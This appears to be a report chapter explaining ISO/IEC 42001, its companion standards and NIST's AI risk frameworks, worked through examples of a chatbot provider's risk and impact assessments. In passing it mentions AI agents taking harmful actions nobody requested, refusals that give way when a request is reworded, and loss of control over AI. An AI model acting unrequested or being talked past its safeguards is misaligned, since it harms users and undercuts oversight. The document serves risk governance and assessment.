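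An auditor could ask what "major" and "suitable" mean, and whether 50 questions are enough to give the valid results that clause 9.1 requires. The company could respond by defining the two words and writing more questions, without changing the 15%. Annex B advises organisations to consider acceptable error rates but doesn't suggest any, and a company doesn't have to justify departing from Annex B in its Statement of Applicability. Both versions of company A could therefore receive the same certificate.

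### Certifying the process and not the performance

The main objection to ISO/IEC 42001 is that a company largely sets the criteria it is assessed against. Some drafters of ISO/IEC 42007 raised the same objection to management system standards in general. The company chooses its own objectives, risk criteria and test criteria, and its own managers accept the risk that remains. The standard doesn't set a minimum level of performance for any AI system. It uses "performance" for the results of both AI systems and the management system, but the performance that clause 9.1 requires the company to evaluate is that of the management system.

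*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues that an organisation can comply with ISO standards while deploying a system that is biased, unsafe or uncontrollable in a particular setting. Consistent with this, the AIQI Consortium thinks a new company may be able to seek certification before it is fully operational, provided it can show that its policies and procedures are in place.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares four AI standards and frameworks from an insurer's point of view. It finds that ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion standard on risk, ISO/IEC 23894, don't mention hallucinations, the false statements that a model makes up and presents as fact. The closest provision it identifies in ISO/IEC 42001 is control A.6.2.4. NIST's Generative AI Profile covers hallucinations under the term "confabulation" and recommends ways to measure and reduce them.

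The report discloses that three of its authors, including the lead author, work for the company behind AIUC-1, a competing standard with controls specifically for hallucinations. This conflict of interest matters for how the report ranks the standards, but the finding is easy to check, and the word "hallucination" doesn't appear in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC 42001. Trout and colleagues go too far, though, in writing that the standard offers no further guidance on A.6.2.4. Annex B has about a page of guidance on matters such as test data and error rates, although none is specific to hallucinations.

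The standard's lack of a threshold for false answers probably matters more than the missing word. A chatbot provider whose risk assessment ignored false answers would struggle to defend it to a competent auditor. But if the provider listed the risk and then tolerated a high rate of false answers, the auditor could not point to a maximum rate in the standard that the provider had exceeded.

Defenders of the standard reply that it has to fit every kind of AI. The same text applies to a bank's credit scoring, a camera that checks fruit and a chatbot, and no single error rate would make sense for all three. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), the catalogue page for the standard, presents this breadth as the reason it is useful to any business. Thresholds also go out of date, and a hallucination limit set in December 2023 would be of little use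 for assessing the models on sale now. Trout and colleagues expect ISO/IEC 42001 to be revised about every five years, while AIUC-1 changes every quarter, which makes it more demanding but also somewhat harder for companies to keep up with.

The standard also helps by making a company write its choices down. If company A tolerates serious errors in 15% of answers, that figure is in a document and a manager has approved it. A customer who obtains the document can object to the figure, which is harder when a company has never set one.

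ISO/IEC 42001 does not set the figure itself. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) notes that the standard leaves the meaning of unacceptable or high risk to context, contract or, in the EU, law. Annex D encourages companies to combine the standard with others for their sector, such as ISO 13485 for medical devices. For methods of measuring AI systems, the AIQI Consortium points to ISO/IEC 4213 and ISO/IEC 29119-11, and to two unfinished projects, 23281 and 23282, whose subjects include detecting hallucinations.

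Other documents assess the AI system directly. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) uses a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), written for AI that controls physical machines, proposes adding a separate technical judgement to each line of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit without changing the auditor's original finding. Keeping the judgement and the finding separate seems wise, because a reader can then see when a company followed its procedure but the system still fell short. Certifying the product as well as the management system goes further, but requires a scheme designed to do both.

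A contract is the simplest way for a customer to add a threshold. Suppose an insurer's contract with B allows unsupported claims in no more than 2% of answers. B has to consider that requirement under clause 4.2, and its AI policy already commits it to meeting applicable requirements. An auditor can then compare B's test records with the 2% limit. The contract should also specify the test questions and who marks the answers, since B could otherwise meet the limit by choosing easy questions.

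## Assessing risks and effects on people

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to carry out both a risk assessment and an impact assessment of its AI. In the risk assessment, the company looks for anything that could help or hinder its own objectives for AI. In the impact assessment, it studies the effects its systems could have on individuals, groups and society, whether or not they would also harm the company. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on risk assessment and ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment.

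### How the two assessments differ

Risk assessments and impact assessments overlap. A risk assessment also has to cover consequences for individuals and societies, and the company has to consider the results of its impact assessment when it assesses risk. The two differ mainly in where the company starts looking for problems.

Suppose company A's chatbot falsely tells a user that a named schoolteacher has a criminal record. The teacher has never used the chatbot and may never find out, so A may lose nothing. A search for risks that starts from A's objectives could easily miss this problem, while one that starts from the people affected should find it.

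The table draws on the text of ISO/IEC 42001 in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition.

| | Risk assessment | Impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The company's objectives for AI | The system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse |
| Consequences for | The company, individuals and societies | Individuals, groups and societies |
| Result | A level for each risk, compared with the company's criteria | A documented account of effects, which feeds the risk assessment |
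| When to repeat | At planned intervals, and when significant changes "are proposed or occur" | At planned intervals, and when significant changes "are proposed to occur" |

The last row leaves a small gap when a significant change occurs that nobody proposed, such as the chatbot suddenly becoming popular with teenagers. A must then repeat its risk assessment, but on a literal reading it can leave the impact assessment until the next planned date. It would be better to repeat both, since the new risk assessment depends on knowing how the chatbot affects teenagers.

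Schellman describes how StackAware, a company that uses OpenAI's speech-to-text service, did the two assessments. In its risk assessment, StackAware identified political bias, copyright infringement, and model collapse, in which models get worse after training on other models' output. Its impact assessment covered effects outside the company, in areas such as law and public policy. Political bias could have gone in either assessment. The choice matters little as long as the finding reaches the risk assessment, where the company decides what to do about it.

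### The steps in ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 23894 is an AI supplement to ISO 31000, ISO's general risk management guidance, and readers need both. The official preview of the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2024), shows that the two standards share a clause structure. For several general principles, such as making risk management part of all activities, ISO/IEC 23894 reads "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018".

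iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), a catalogue entry for the European edition, lists the steps of the process. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out what most of them have to achieve:

1. **Set the scope, context and criteria.** The company decides which systems to cover and which risks it will accept, ideally before it sees any results.
2. **Identify risks.** It looks for events that could affect its objectives, and for their causes.
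3. **Analyse them.** It assesses the consequences of each risk and, "where applicable", a realistic likelihood, then gives the risk a level.
4. **Evaluate them.** It compares each level with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first.
5. **Treat them.** It can drop the feature, make the harm less likely or less severe, share the cost through insurance or a contract, or accept the risk.
6. **Monitor and review.** It checks whether the treatment worked. If not, ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to review the treatment and update the plan.

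The company consults the people concerned and keeps records throughout.

Risk identification takes up about three pages of ISO/IEC 23894, more than any other step. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* describes the method as examining the objectives that matter for AI, such as fairness or safety, together with the sources of risk. Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 lists seven such sources and refers to ISO/IEC 23894 for detail. The examples here apply these sources to a chatbot.

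| Risk source | Example |
|---|---|
| Complexity of the environment | Users can ask about anything, in many languages |
| Lack of transparency and explainability | The provider cannot tell a user why the model gave an answer |
| Level of automation | Nobody checks an answer before the user reads it |
| Machine learning | The training data contains outdated or deliberately corrupted text |
| Hardware | Answers change when the provider moves the model to different chips |
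| Life cycle | An engineer removes an old filter that a newer feature relied on |
| Technology readiness | Nobody knows the limits of a new feature, or users trust a familiar one too much |

The list omits deliberate misuse by users, which is one of the main worries about generative AI. A provider that uses only these seven headings could overlook it. NIST's Generative AI Profile has a list written for this kind of system.

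ISO/IEC 23894 adds more to ISO 31000's guidance on whom to consult. SIST's preview advises talking to diverse groups inside and outside the organisation, who can identify people the data represents poorly or decisions that need human oversight. For a chatbot that people ask about their health, A could consult a pharmacist and a patients' group.

Standards also define "risk" differently, according to the preview. In ISO 31000, a risk can be a good or bad deviation from an objective, while in safety standards the term covers only bad outcomes. ISO/IEC 42001 uses the broad definition but lets a company adopt one that suits its sector. A company using the broad definition should record benefits separately from harms, so that no one can argue that a thousand helpful answers about medicines offset one poisoning.

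### Impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005

ISO/IEC published ISO/IEC 42005 in May 2025. Much of its advice on process is public in the final draft from that January, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), though the draft's wording may differ slightly from the published standard.

ISO (2025) recommends assessing a system throughout its life, from design to monitoring after release. The draft lists changes that should prompt a company to consider a new assessment, including changes to the law, to where the company operates, and to the system's users, data, performance or operating environment. The company should finish the new assessment before making the change. A chatbot provider that replaces its model every few months would therefore need to build assessments into its release schedule.

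A company can sort its systems first and fully assess only the "high-risk" ones, provided it documents what counts as high-risk. The draft suggests using a short version of the assessment to sort them. Dhiman writes that ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment where a system could have a high impact, but clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4 contain no such condition. A company that wants a certificate should therefore keep the short assessment on file for every system it screens out.

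The draft's examples of people who can contribute are mostly insiders: researchers, sales and security staff, lawyers and labour representatives. It also mentions "other relevant interested parties", which could include users and people affected by the system. Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 goes further, advising providers to take account of the needs of children, elderly people, people with impairments and workers, and to consult experts and users where necessary.

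The draft defines foreseeable misuse as use that the developer or provider didn't intend but that can result from the "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". Someone who asks a writing assistant about a drug dose is misusing it in this sense, though they have done nothing wrong. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon fits the definition poorly, because a provider would hardly consider that person an intended user. Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 separately advises organisations to analyse how people could misuse their systems to harm society, so an assessor should look for both kinds of misuse in the record.

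The draft defines an impact assessment as a process by which a company has "considered" its effects on people. The definition in ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter, because the company must identify, evaluate and address them. An assessment that only describes a harm might meet the first definition but would not meet the second.

### False medical advice from company A's chatbot

Company A's chatbot is not meant for medical advice, but people ask it about their health in 300,000 conversations a year. All the figures in this example are assumptions.

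A starts with the impact assessment. The table's headings follow the contents list in the published standard, BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025).

| What to record | Company A's entry |
|---|---|
| Intended and unintended uses | Office writing and research; not medical advice |
| Data | Training text includes health forums and outdated medical guidelines |
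| Model | Version 3.2, which states wrong doses as confidently as right ones |
| Deployment environment | Used at home and at work, in English and Spanish, with no clinician involved |
| People directly affected | Users, including teenagers |
| Other people affected | Children and elderly relatives in users' care |
| Benefits | Quick explanations of medical terms and letters |
| Harms and failures | Wrong doses, dangerous drug combinations, missed emergencies |
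| Foreseeable misuse | Users ask what to take, or whether they need a doctor |
| Measures | A warning in the terms of use, which few people read |

Two doctors then mark 1,000 of the chatbot's answers to health questions and find 12 with an error that could injure someone who followed the advice. Six of these are among the 800 English answers (0.75%) and six are among the 200 Spanish answers (3%). A would have missed this difference if it had ignored the entry on languages.

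Next comes the risk assessment. At an error rate of 1.2%, the chatbot gives 3,600 dangerous answers a year. A assumes that one in 100 leads to an injury that needs treatment, because many people check the advice, ignore it or come to no harm. That makes 36 injuries a year. A scores its risks on two scales:

| Score | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than once in 100 years | Inconvenience |
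| 2 | Once in 10 to 100 years | Harm that needs no treatment |
| 3 | Once in 1 to 10 years | Injury that needs treatment |
| 4 | 1 to 10 times a year | Death or permanent disability |
| 5 | More than 10 times a year | Many deaths |

A multiplies the two scores and accepts a risk if the result is 12 or less. False medical advice scores 5 × 3 = 15, so A has to treat that risk.

A adds a filter that detects questions about doses, drug combinations and urgent symptoms in both languages, and replaces the model's answer with a fixed message directing the user to a pharmacist or the emergency services. Blocking every health question would remove most of the risk, but it would also remove the useful answers, and some users would turn to worse sources.

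The doctors mark 1,000 new answers in the same mix of languages and find one dangerous error. The residual risk (what remains after treatment) is 300 dangerous answers and 3 injuries a year, which scores 4 × 3 = 12. Management accepts this risk in writing, asks the doctors to check a fresh sample every month, and requires a new assessment before A changes the model.

The managers should also know how uncertain that 12 is. One error in 1,000 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.56% at 95% confidence. At that rate, there would be about 17 injuries a year and the score would be 15 again. The assumption that one dangerous answer in 100 causes an injury is even weaker, because A doesn't know what users do after they close the chatbot. A larger test would give a more precise error rate, but it wouldn't show how often dangerous answers cause injuries.

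### What happens when the criteria change

The decision to accept the risk depends as much on A's criteria as on the chatbot. The next table applies four possible criteria to the same injuries.

| Criterion | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| A's scales, accepting up to 12 | 15: treat | 12: accept |
| A's scales, accepting up to 10 | 15: treat | 12: treat further |
| No more than one expected injury a year | 36 injuries: treat | 3 injuries: treat further |
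| Likelihood per conversation, with anything under 1 in 1,000 scored as 1, accepting up to 12 | 3: accept | 3: accept |

Under the last criterion, A would never have added the filter, because 36 injuries in 300,000 conversations, or about 1 in 8,300, looks negligible. If A had ten times as many users, there would be 360 injuries a year and the score would still be 3. An assessor should check what a likelihood scale counts. For a product with many users, the number of people harmed in a year is usually more informative than the rate per conversation.

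A could also reach a low score by rating severity by its own costs. Three injury claims a year at $20,000 each would total $60,000, which a profitable company can easily afford. An auditor could object, because clause 6.1.2 also requires the company to assess consequences for individuals and societies.

Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 also suggests comparing an AI system's performance with that of non-AI systems and processes. If people who now ask the chatbot would otherwise rely on a web search that misleads them more often, A may be preventing more injuries than it causes. That could be a fair reason to accept a higher residual risk, but A would need to test the web search on the same questions.

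Because the company chooses its own criteria, an assessor should ask when it set them and whether it changed them after seeing a score.

### Rare and severe harms

Multiplying scores works fairly well for injuries that happen several times a year, but less well as harms become rarer and worse. Suppose one in 50 of the remaining injuries is fatal. There would be one death about every 17 years, which scores 2 × 4 = 8. The deaths would then rank below the injuries, which scored 12, on A's list of risks.

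A also worries that its model could help someone make a weapon that kills 10,000 people. It has no record of such an event, but if its chatbot has run for two years, the annual probability could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. The chatbot also used older models for part of that time. A can therefore learn almost nothing about the likelihood from past events.

If A enters a likelihood of 1 because the event seems remote, the risk scores 1 × 5 = 5 and passes easily. But a score of 1 covers any event expected less than once in 100 years. If the chance is one in 1,000 a year, A should expect an average of 10 deaths a year, about 170 times as many as from false medical advice. If it is one in a million, A should expect 0.01 deaths a year, a sixth as many as from false medical advice. Both probabilities get a score of 1, and A has no data with which to choose between them.

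Insurers face the same problem when they set premiums. Trout and colleagues argue that past losses are a poor guide to future losses from AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, because the length of task that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. The worst incidents also seem to be getting worse. Trout and colleagues contrast invented refund policies in 2022 with wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025. A company that bases its severity scores on past incidents may therefore set them too low.

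One faulty model can also cause losses at many companies at once because, according to Trout and colleagues, three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. On a smaller scale, a fault in A's model would affect B and all of A's other customers on the same day. Each customer might reasonably record the risk as moderate and unlikely. Only A can see the combined effect, so A should assess the fault as one event.

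The report proposes using performance evaluation scores in place of missing loss data, sharing incident records, and modelling catastrophes through formal scenarios. Evaluation scores work well for false medical advice, because A can count dangerous answers. They help less with weapons, because a test can show whether the model gives a beginner useful help, but not how many people will try to build a weapon or how many would succeed. A scenario at least lets A consider how far the harm would spread and what would limit it, without first deciding how likely it is. For the largest risks, including biological weapons and loss of control over AI, Trout and colleagues think ordinary insurance will not be enough, and suggest special mutual insurers and government support.

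Another approach is to decide in advance which uses or outcomes need special treatment. Dhiman contrasts assessing probability and severity in context with the EU AI Act's approach, which mostly assigns systems to risk levels by checking their purpose against a list. Critics cited in the paper argue that the Act's categories may misjudge risk and fit general-purpose AI badly, but assessors can use a list without estimating likelihood. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 similarly defines "sensitive use" as any use that can have a significant adverse impact on people, regardless of probability.

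Company A could combine the two approaches by keeping its scores for common harms and adding this criterion:

> Company A does not release a model that gives a person without specialist training substantial help in making a weapon capable of mass casualties, whatever the estimated likelihood of misuse.

"Substantial help" would still have to be defined in terms a tester can measure. ISO/IEC 42001 allows such a criterion, because it requires likelihood to be assessed only "where applicable".

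There are good arguments for qualitative scales like A's. A company with 40 people working on AI cannot produce a defensible probability for most of its risks, and a figure like "0.03% a year" can look far more exact than the judgement behind it. Scales also let managers compare a privacy leak with a wrong dose in one meeting. They can meet ISO/IEC 42001's requirement for consistent, valid and comparable results if the company defines each level clearly. The speed of change that Trout and colleagues describe also weakens the case for precise figures, which go out of date too.

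These arguments justify using scales for harms that A can observe and count, but not entering a 1 for the weapon, because a 1 means "very unlikely" and A doesn't know the likelihood. A should write "unknown" in the likelihood column and decide how to treat the risk based on its severity and A's test results.

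## Applying the NIST framework and its generative AI profile

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers much of the same ground as ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, but it contains no requirements. It describes the results that good risk management should achieve, and each organisation chooses which to pursue. A companion document, the Generative AI Profile, applies the framework to systems such as chatbots and image generators, and describes how they can fail in much more detail than ISO/IEC 42001 does.

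### The four functions and seven characteristics

The framework divides risk management into four functions, each function into categories, and each category into subcategories. The last two columns of the table show how much of this structure the Generative AI Profile covers.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories | Subcategories with actions in the profile | Actions in the profile |
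|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and limits on acceptable risk | 6 | 19 | 15 | 58 |
| Map | Works out what the system is for, whom it may affect and what could go wrong | 5 | 18 | 9 | 39 |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 4 | 22 | 16 | 72 |
| Manage | Decides how to treat the risks and responds to incidents | 4 | 13 | 9 | 43 |
| Total | | 19 | 72 | 49 | 212 |

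Each subcategory briefly states an outcome. Under GOVERN 1.1, for example, the organisation understands, manages and documents the legal requirements that apply to its AI. Under MEASURE 2.5, it demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable, and documents the conditions beyond which its results may not hold. The framework doesn't specify how to demonstrate this or how reliable the system must be.

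Organizations repeat the functions as needed rather than completing them once in sequence. If company A's tests reveal an unexpected problem, A has to go back to Map and revise its account of what can go wrong.

The framework also names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which Dhiman sets out: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; protection of privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. These characteristics can conflict. If A keeps a log of every conversation, it can trace the cause of a complaint more easily, but it holds more private information that could leak. A has to decide which matters more in each case, and an assessor can ask to see the reasons for its decision.

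### The twelve risks in the profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) has the same main title as the framework, but its subtitle identifies it as the Generative AI Profile. Citing its number, NIST AI 600-1, avoids confusion. It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
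| Confabulation | False content that the system presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and advice to commit crimes or self-harm |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal data, and correct or incorrect guesses about private matters |
| Environmental impacts | Energy use and emissions from training and running models |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Stereotypes, worse performance for some groups or languages, and output that is too uniform |
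| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, unjustified distrust and emotional attachment |
| Information integrity | Misinformation, and deliberate disinformation such as deepfakes |
| Information security | Help with cyberattacks, and attacks on the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and intimate images of adults without their consent |
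| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from suppliers that nobody has properly checked |

The list includes deliberate misuse, which the risk sources in ISO/IEC 42001 omit. It also mixes different kinds of risk. In a footnote, NIST suggests sorting the risks into faults in the model, misuse by people and effects on society, with data privacy in all three groups. This helps a provider decide who should deal with each risk. For example, engineers may be able to reduce confabulation by changing the model, but they can't prevent over-reliance without also studying users.

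### How the suggested actions work

Each of the 212 actions has an identifier, such as MS-2.5-003 for the third action under MEASURE 2.5. The other functions use the prefixes GV, MP and MG. Each action has tags for the risks it addresses, and each subcategory lists the tasks its actions are relevant to, such as AI development or procurement.

An assessor can use the tags to find the actions for one risk. Confabulation has 18 and environmental impacts have 4. But the tags are incomplete. For example, MP-2.3-003, which suggests documenting how the company checks the facts in its system's output, is tagged for information integrity but not for confabulation.

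NIST doesn't expect every company to take every action. Company B, which builds on A's model, would probably start with the actions that concern suppliers. These include reviewing the documentation of third-party models (MG-3.1-005), reassessing risks after connecting a model to a new set of documents (MG-3.1-003), and getting a contractual right to evaluate a supplier's processes (GV-6.1-006). A would focus more on checking its training data for private, illegal or dangerous material (MS-2.6-002).

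The actions also differ in how easy they are to assess. GV-1.3-007 suggests a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk, and an assessor can ask to see the plan. MS-4.2-003 suggests using "interpretability and explainability methods" to check that a system's decisions match its purpose, which could involve anything from a few hours' work to a major research programme. A customer who writes an action this broad into a contract should specify the method and the expected result.

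The 23 subcategories without actions in the profile still matter. NIST published suggested actions for the whole framework in a separate Playbook, which it encourages generative AI companies to use alongside the profile.

### The four priorities

NIST drew the profile's actions mainly from a public working group that considered only four subjects: governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. This explains why the profile is detailed in some places and thin in others.

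On governance, NIST advises companies to adapt the controls they already have, such as risk levels, audits and rules for suppliers, instead of building a separate system. It also suggests protecting whistleblowers who report a well-substantiated danger to public safety (GV-2.1-005).

Content provenance is the origin and history of a piece of content. Companies can record it with watermarks, digital signatures or metadata, and MS-2.7-005 suggests measuring how often these methods wrongly flag or miss generated content. The profile covers provenance at length, and about a third of all its actions carry the information integrity tag. That emphasis suits a company that generates realistic video better than it suits A's text chatbot, since a user can remove any metadata from a chatbot's answer by retyping it.

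NIST warns that existing pre-deployment tests may be inadequate, unsystematic or a poor match for real use, and that a good score on a professional licensing exam doesn't show that a model is reliable in that profession. It recommends supplementing laboratory tests with feedback from affected groups, field tests with users, and red-teaming.

GV-4.3-002 lists the minimum contents of an incident disclosure report, including the system, the date, a description, the effects and the people affected. Much of the practice remains unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. Its list of future work includes clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. A, B and the insurers they serve therefore need to agree in their contracts who reports what to whom.

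### Confabulation under all four functions

NIST uses the term "confabulation" and notes that some commenters objected to "hallucination" because it attributes human traits to software. Its definition covers false facts, as well as output that departs from the prompt or contradicts an earlier answer in the same conversation. The system may also invent reasoning or citations to support a false answer. A test that counts only false facts would therefore miss part of the risk.

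Suppose company A plans a feature that supports the chatbot's answers with links to web pages. The figures that follow are invented.

Under Govern, NIST suggests in GV-1.3-002 setting minimum thresholds for releasing a system. A decides to release the feature only if no more than 3% of links fail, meaning that the page doesn't exist or doesn't support the answer. NIST gives no figure, so A has to choose and defend its own, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001.

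No action under Map is tagged for confabulation. The closest are MP-2.3-001, on comparing output with known correct answers, and MP-2.3-003, on fact-checking. A studies what people ask and finds that a third of questions are about recent events. It decides to have two testers open each link and judge whether the page supports the answer.

Under Measure, MS-2.5-003 suggests verifying sources and citations before release and during use. The testers open 500 links. Nine lead to pages that don't exist and 21 to pages that don't support the answer, a failure rate of 6%. A postpones the release and adds a step that opens each page and removes the link if it finds no matching passage. In a new test, 10 of 500 links fail, or 2%.

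MS-2.13-001 suggests examining measurement error. With ten failures in 500, the true failure rate could still be above 3%, and for 12 of the pages, the testers disagreed about whether the page supported the answer. A gives both facts to the manager who approves the release.

Under Manage, suggested action MG-4.1-002 is to monitor for confabulation after release. Each month, A checks 200 links from real conversations. In the third month, 14 links (7%) fail, nearly all in answers about recent events. A turns off links for such answers, records the problem in line with suggested action MG-4.3-002, and returns to Map to work out why it didn't find the problem with its test questions. The team had written those questions months earlier about news pages that were already stable.

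An assessor could follow the same path through A's records and use the dates to check that A set the 3% limit before it saw any results.

### What the profile leaves out

NIST limited the profile to risks that had an evidence base in July 2024, and left out "speculative risks" that more advanced systems might pose. This kept the list short, but some of the evidence is now out of date. NIST cited research in which language models gave little more help with biological weapons than a search engine, and reports that models could find some vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them in cyberattacks. A provider can't use findings about the models of early 2024 to show that a model released in late 2026 is safe.

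NIST has started to update its guidance in separate documents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft, SP 2400-801, on measuring how much AI improves people's ability to perform a task. The comment period closes on 22 February 2027. The draft comes from CAISI, which by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

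None of the profile's twelve risks specifically covers an AI agent that takes harmful actions nobody asked for. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the US security agencies NSA and CISA, offers ten voluntary practices for such incidents. Dhiman compares the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act, and finds a widening gap between AI agents and all three texts.

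The profile gives providers a way to add risks to its list of twelve. MS-3.2-001 suggests a process for identifying new risks with the help of outsiders, and MS-1.1-009 suggests recording any risks the provider can't measure and explaining why. A provider whose list still has exactly the twelve entries from 2024 has probably not taken these two actions. An assessor should ask what the provider has considered adding since then.

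### Misuse of powerful models: AI 800-1

The profile covers twelve risks, including weapons and cyberattacks. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second public draft of NIST AI 800-1, deals only with deliberate misuse that threatens public safety. It applies to large, general-purpose models that perform well at dangerous tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. The guidance is voluntary and is mainly for the company that first develops the model.

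It sets seven objectives. The developer identifies how people might misuse the model, plans how to manage that risk, and protects the model from theft where necessary. It then measures the risk, adds safeguards before deployment, monitors for misuse and discloses its practices.

The draft concerns marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. Suppose testers give volunteers ten harmless tasks that stand in for steps in a dangerous project. Volunteers with a search engine complete three on average, and volunteers who also have Company A's model complete four. The model's marginal effect is one task. Testing the model without a comparison group couldn't show this. Company A could use a test like this to define "substantial help" in its rule about weapons, though it would still have to decide how large an effect is too large.

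NIST warns that such measurements can overstate or understate risk. Early tests that use few resources may suggest a danger that more realistic tests don't confirm. Tests may also miss a danger because developers lack the expertise or resources to imitate a determined attacker, or because a fully realistic test could be dangerous or unethical. Safeguards are often brittle, since a model that refuses a harmful request may comply when someone rewords it.

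The most practical part for assessors is the division of work along the supply chain. NIST points outside evaluators to the objectives on identifying, measuring, mitigating and monitoring misuse. A company in B's position should start from the information its supplier shares and concentrate on safeguards and monitoring. Appendices apply the guidance to chemical and biological misuse and to cyberattacks.

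The draft of AI 800-1 doesn't cover accidents or smaller specialised models. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, pointed out that the draft also doesn't help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination. A provider that follows AI 800-1 therefore still needs the generative AI profile or something like it.

NIST closed the comment period on AI 800-1 in March 2025 and has not published a final version. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists the consultation as still in processing, and the second draft was the only version on the center's list of updates in early December 2026. A contract that refers to AI 800-1 should therefore name the January 2025 draft.

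### Monitoring deployed systems: AI 800-4

The profile suggests monitoring in many places but gives little detail on how to do it. NIST AI 800-4, a 2026 report from the same center, examines current practices and challenges in monitoring AI systems after deployment. NIST based it on workshops with practitioners and a systematic review of the literature. (The preceding report in the series, AI 800-3, concerns the statistics of benchmarks.)

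AI 800-4 describes practices and problems, so an assessor can use it to prepare questions but not as a checklist. An assessor of company A could ask how it chooses the 200 links it checks each month, who reads the results, and what failure rate requires someone to act. Collecting logs, even millions of them, doesn't count as monitoring if the provider can't answer the last question.

In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it presents as support for a security model in which developers keep monitoring and updating their AI systems. The proof extends to AI the logic behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that some true statements in mathematics have no proof within a given system. Under that security model, a provider's plan for finding and fixing new weaknesses deserves as much attention as its tests before release.

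### The revision and the profile for critical infrastructure

NIST is revising the framework but had not released a new version by December 2026. The White House told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change, according to the web page for NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023).

That instruction concerns the framework, and NIST has not announced what will happen to the profile. Applying the same instruction to the profile could have a large effect, because about 70 of its actions refer to the information integrity risk, which includes misinformation. Renumbering the framework would also cause trouble, because the profile's action numbers refer to the framework's subcategories, as MS-2.5-003 does to MEASURE 2.5. Companies should cite "AI RMF 1.0" and "NIST AI 600-1, July 2024" in contracts and reports,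 so that a new edition doesn't change what they promised.

A provider has no good reason to wait for the revision. Even if NIST deletes some of the words that describe the risks in the profile, those risks will remain, and customers may still ask about bias or false information.

On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for another profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. The profile is meant to guide operators towards specific risk management practices. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last updated on 30 September 2026, still lists only the concept note. The note gives assessors nothing to check yet, but a provider that sells to power companies should expect them to ask about the finished profile.

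### Showing use of the framework without a certificate

The NIST framework has no official certification, and certifying against it would be hard because each organisation decides which outcomes apply to it and how far to pursue them. Two competent auditors could examine the same company and disagree about whether it had done enough, and nothing in the framework would settle the disagreement.

Companies can instead document how they use it. The framework suggests describing the organisation's current position and its target, then planning how to close the gap. For the Generative AI Profile, a provider could go further and keep a record of every action, similar to the Statement of Applicability in ISO/IEC 42001. An extract for company A might look like this:

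| Action | Decision | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-002 Minimum thresholds | Adopted | Release policy with the 3% limit, dated before the first test |
| MS-2.5-003 Checking citations | Adopted | Two test records and the monthly samples |
| MP-4.1-007 Re-evaluating models built on third-party models | Left out | A trains its own model |
| MS-2.12-004 Checking carbon offsets | Left out | A buys no offsets |
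| A's own action: tests for actions that nobody requested | Postponed | The chatbot can't act in other software; A will run the tests before it adds that ability |

A customer can check such a record against the evidence. A bare claim to be "aligned with NIST" gives the customer nothing to check.

Mappings between documents are a weaker kind of evidence. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, compared all 72 subcategories with a private set of controls and found that the controls meet 47 directly and 25 in part. Saxton drafted the mapping with AI assistance and reviewed it the next day. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2026) maps the profile in a similar way. These mappings can save a company from doing the same work twice, but they only compare texts and don't show whether the company carries out the controls.

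Buyers can also use the framework to write their own tests. In *Operationalizing Regulations into Code*, Quintino, Moura and Calegário (2026) built a method for choosing a language model for software engineering. They based criteria such as resistance to prompt injection and a documented hallucination rate on the NIST texts, and others on laws and ISO/IEC 42001. Some criteria add to a model's score, but a model that fails any of five "knock-out" criteria is excluded.

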